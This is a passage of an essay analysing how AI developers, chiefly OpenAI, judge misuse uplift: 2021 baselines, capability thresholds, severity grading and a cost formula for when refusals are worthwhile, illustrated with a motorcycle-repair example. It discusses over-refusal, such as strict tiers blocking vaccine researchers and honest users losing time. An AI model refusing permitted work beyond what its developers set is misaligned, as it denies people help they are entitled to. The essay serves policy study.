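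The meaning of "unlimited access" is less clear. If the novice is treated as already having everything published by 2021, the rule is just the availability test with a cutoff date. If he has the documents but still has to find the right ones, understand them and notice their mistakes, the rule covers all five kinds of help.

The rest of the framework supports the broader reading. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the same outcome without frontier AI on that scale, with that kind of attacker, or at that cost. The cost condition matters for aggregating public information. A program that profiles three hundred people overnight does work that one person could hardly have afforded in 2021, even if everything in the profiles is public. The harm may still be far smaller than the framework is meant to cover.

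OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study studied subjects such as English and philosophy and might not qualify, so the study's large gain is only indirect evidence about this threshold. The undergraduates in the laboratory trial, half of them from biology-related subjects, fit the definition better.

A fixed baseline gets less accurate every year. With a 2021 baseline, a model that repeats an article from 2024 gets credit for help that anyone could have found without AI. Researchers also can't recruit a control group with only the knowledge people had in 2021, because people remember what they have learned from chatbots since then. If the developer moves the baseline forward to fix these problems, the new baseline includes some of the help that AI has added in the meantime. OpenAI already uses a 2024 baseline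 in another part of the framework, where it compares AI's help with AI research against what its own researchers could do that year.

The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, and that much of the document dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new edition among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

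### Why a credible baseline is hard to set

Even with the year settled, someone still has to measure how well people do without AI. The specialists who met in Washington in June 2025 thought this was especially hard in biology. In its January 2026 report on the meeting, the Federation of American Scientists attributes the difficulty to uncertain biological data, results that vary with place and environment, and laboratory work that depends on tacit knowledge.

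Suppose novices without AI finish a task 5 per cent of the time in one laboratory and 15 per cent in another, for reasons nobody has measured. A model that adds 5 percentage points in both places doubles the success rate in the first but raises it by only a third in the second. A developer who runs one trial won't know which result to expect in the next laboratory. Several participants said that uplift also depends on access to equipment and materials, so a figure from a well-stocked university laboratory may be a poor guide to the uplift for someone working alone.

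Testing is also slower than AI development. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models created in 2022. A fixed baseline doesn't solve this problem, because the AI being tested is out of date. Participants also noted that people switch between models and connect them to other tools, so a trial of a single model can understate what its users could do.

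The specialists wanted tests that resemble real use, with explicit assumptions about what the user has. Some suggested publishing the general findings and sharing sensitive details only through protected channels. This makes sense for pathogen research, but it keeps outsiders from checking the details behind a developer's decision. Pozen made a similar complaint about the mosaic theory.

In a background paper for the meeting, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, asked when AI help becomes significant. He asked whether it might be when a model solves a weapons design problem that no untrained person could. But that test would measure what the model can do alone, and novices in the trials often did worse than the models they were using.

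The institute also funded the meeting, and the report doesn't give the number of participants who agreed with each point. Still, the inconclusive laboratory trial with novices supports their main worry. Many participants thought that governments and companies could reduce the risk without a precise uplift figure by adding protections such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Thresholds for a whole model

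Developers mostly use comparisons of this kind to judge models, not individual answers. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High and while it develops one rated Critical. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Meta's framework, which OpenAI credits as an influence on its own criteria, uses the phrase "uniquely enable".

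Taken literally, "uniquely" is a very strict condition. An AI model doesn't uniquely enable the motorcycle repair if any good mechanic could do it, or if another developer has an equally capable model. OpenAI's "net new" condition avoids both problems because its baseline is what a particular kind of attacker could do without any frontier AI.

A threshold based on what novices achieve can count all five kinds of help, as long as the tests include tasks where each kind is useful. But it doesn't determine which questions the model should answer. Once a model is rated High, the developer must still decide which messages its filters should block. Below the threshold, the developer has no reason under this rule to block anything, even an answer that would add a lot of help.

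A threshold also needs a policy for unclear evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it treated one version as High in biology although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It later treated Astra as High on similar grounds. This reverses the burden of proof that Kapoor and colleagues placed on critics of open models. The laboratory trial does not show an added risk, as Kapoor and colleagues would require. It also does not rule one out, as OpenAI would require, because its range of plausible effects extends to more than a doubling.

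In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

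The difference may come from how OpenAI defined the thresholds. Testers can watch a model attack a computer system by itself, but they need a trial with people to learn what a novice can do in a laboratory. The Critical cyber threshold doesn't involve a novice, so it measures what the model can do without comparing that to what a person could already do.

These thresholds affect how a developer treats its models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of research projects related to Astra and cybersecurity remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. That protects against misuse of the model as a whole, but it doesn't help a filter decide whether to allow one question about a published fact.

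### Grading by severity

Under severity grading, the developer applies a strict limit to subjects where the worst outcome is mass death, whether or not the content is public, and a looser limit to everything else.

The earlier comparison of costs shows why this can make sense. Refusing was worthwhile when $m \cdot U \cdot H$, the expected harm from malicious users, was greater than $n \cdot c$, the cost to honest ones. The smallest uplift that justifies refusal is therefore

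$$U^* = \frac{n \cdot c}{m \cdot H}$$

In the earlier example, honest users lost about 25 working years in total because of refusals, and ten people asked with bad intentions. If we crudely count a life as 40 working years, and a successful attack would kill one person, refusing is worthwhile only if answering would raise each attacker's chance of success by at least 6 percentage points. If the attack would kill a thousand people, an increase of about 0.006 points is enough.

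No practical trial could detect an uplift of 0.006 points, since detecting even a doubling of the odds takes hundreds of people. So for the worst harms, a developer can't wait for a measurement, and severity grading doesn't require one. But the calculation assumes that ten people would attempt each kind of attack. Probably fewer would try to kill a thousand people, and if only one did, the required uplift would be ten times as high.

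OpenAI already grades by severity, but its documents draw the line in different places. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Model Spec's red lines also cover child abuse and mass surveillance, along with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz found that the October 2026 edition left those red lines unchanged. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet laws in California and the European Union, covers harmful manipulation, which is not among the three areas the Preparedness Framework tracks.

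The rule's strict tier can block all five kinds of help, but only if the developer recognises the subject, and an ordinary question about a failed laboratory step may not mention a dangerous organism. The strict tier also restricts vaccine researchers, whose work overlaps with the work it is meant to stop. One option in the Federation of American Scientists' report is to give users graduated access to biological capabilities and monitor how they use them.

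In the loose tier, the rule blocks little, which is a problem when small harms add up. A profile of one person might do limited damage, but a program can produce hundreds of profiles. A developer that grades each request by the worst harm one answer could cause would miss the combined harm.

### Two requests under all four rules

To compare the rules on harmless requests, suppose a developer wanted to keep beginners from getting old motorcycles running. A beginner with an old motorcycle first asks for its valve clearance, which has been in a forum post since 2009. A week later she reports a good spark, a dry plug and a full carburettor bowl, and asks why the engine won't start.

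| Rule | Valve clearance | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detail limit | Probably refuse, because it is an exact setting | Refuse cleaning instructions, but perhaps allow a one-sentence explanation |
| 2021 baseline | Allow, if she could have found the post and recognised her engine | Refuse, if a beginner with the tools of 2021 would usually have stayed stuck |
| Capability threshold | Undecided | Undecided |
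| Severity grading | Refuse in the strict tier, allow in the loose one | Refuse in the strict tier, allow in the loose one |

The detail limit can block the answer that adds less and allow the one that adds more. It withholds a number she could have looked up, but may allow "fuel is not reaching the cylinder", which could save her several failed attempts. The 2021 baseline is the only rule in the table that separates the requests by how much the answer adds. But applying it requires estimating what a beginner would have done in 2021, when forum members might well have diagnosed her engine within a week.

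Developers can combine these rules. OpenAI already uses its red lines to mark the most serious subjects, its High rating to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and its detail limit to judge individual answers. It could also run occasional trials against a fixed baseline to check whether the limit is blocking the help that matters.

The short diagnosis might still get through. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer could prevent this by treating any reply to a reported failure as detailed help, whatever its length. The model can often recognise such a report because the user describes what she tried and what happened. But honest researchers often report failed experiments, so the developer would have to give them another way to get help, such as a vetted account.
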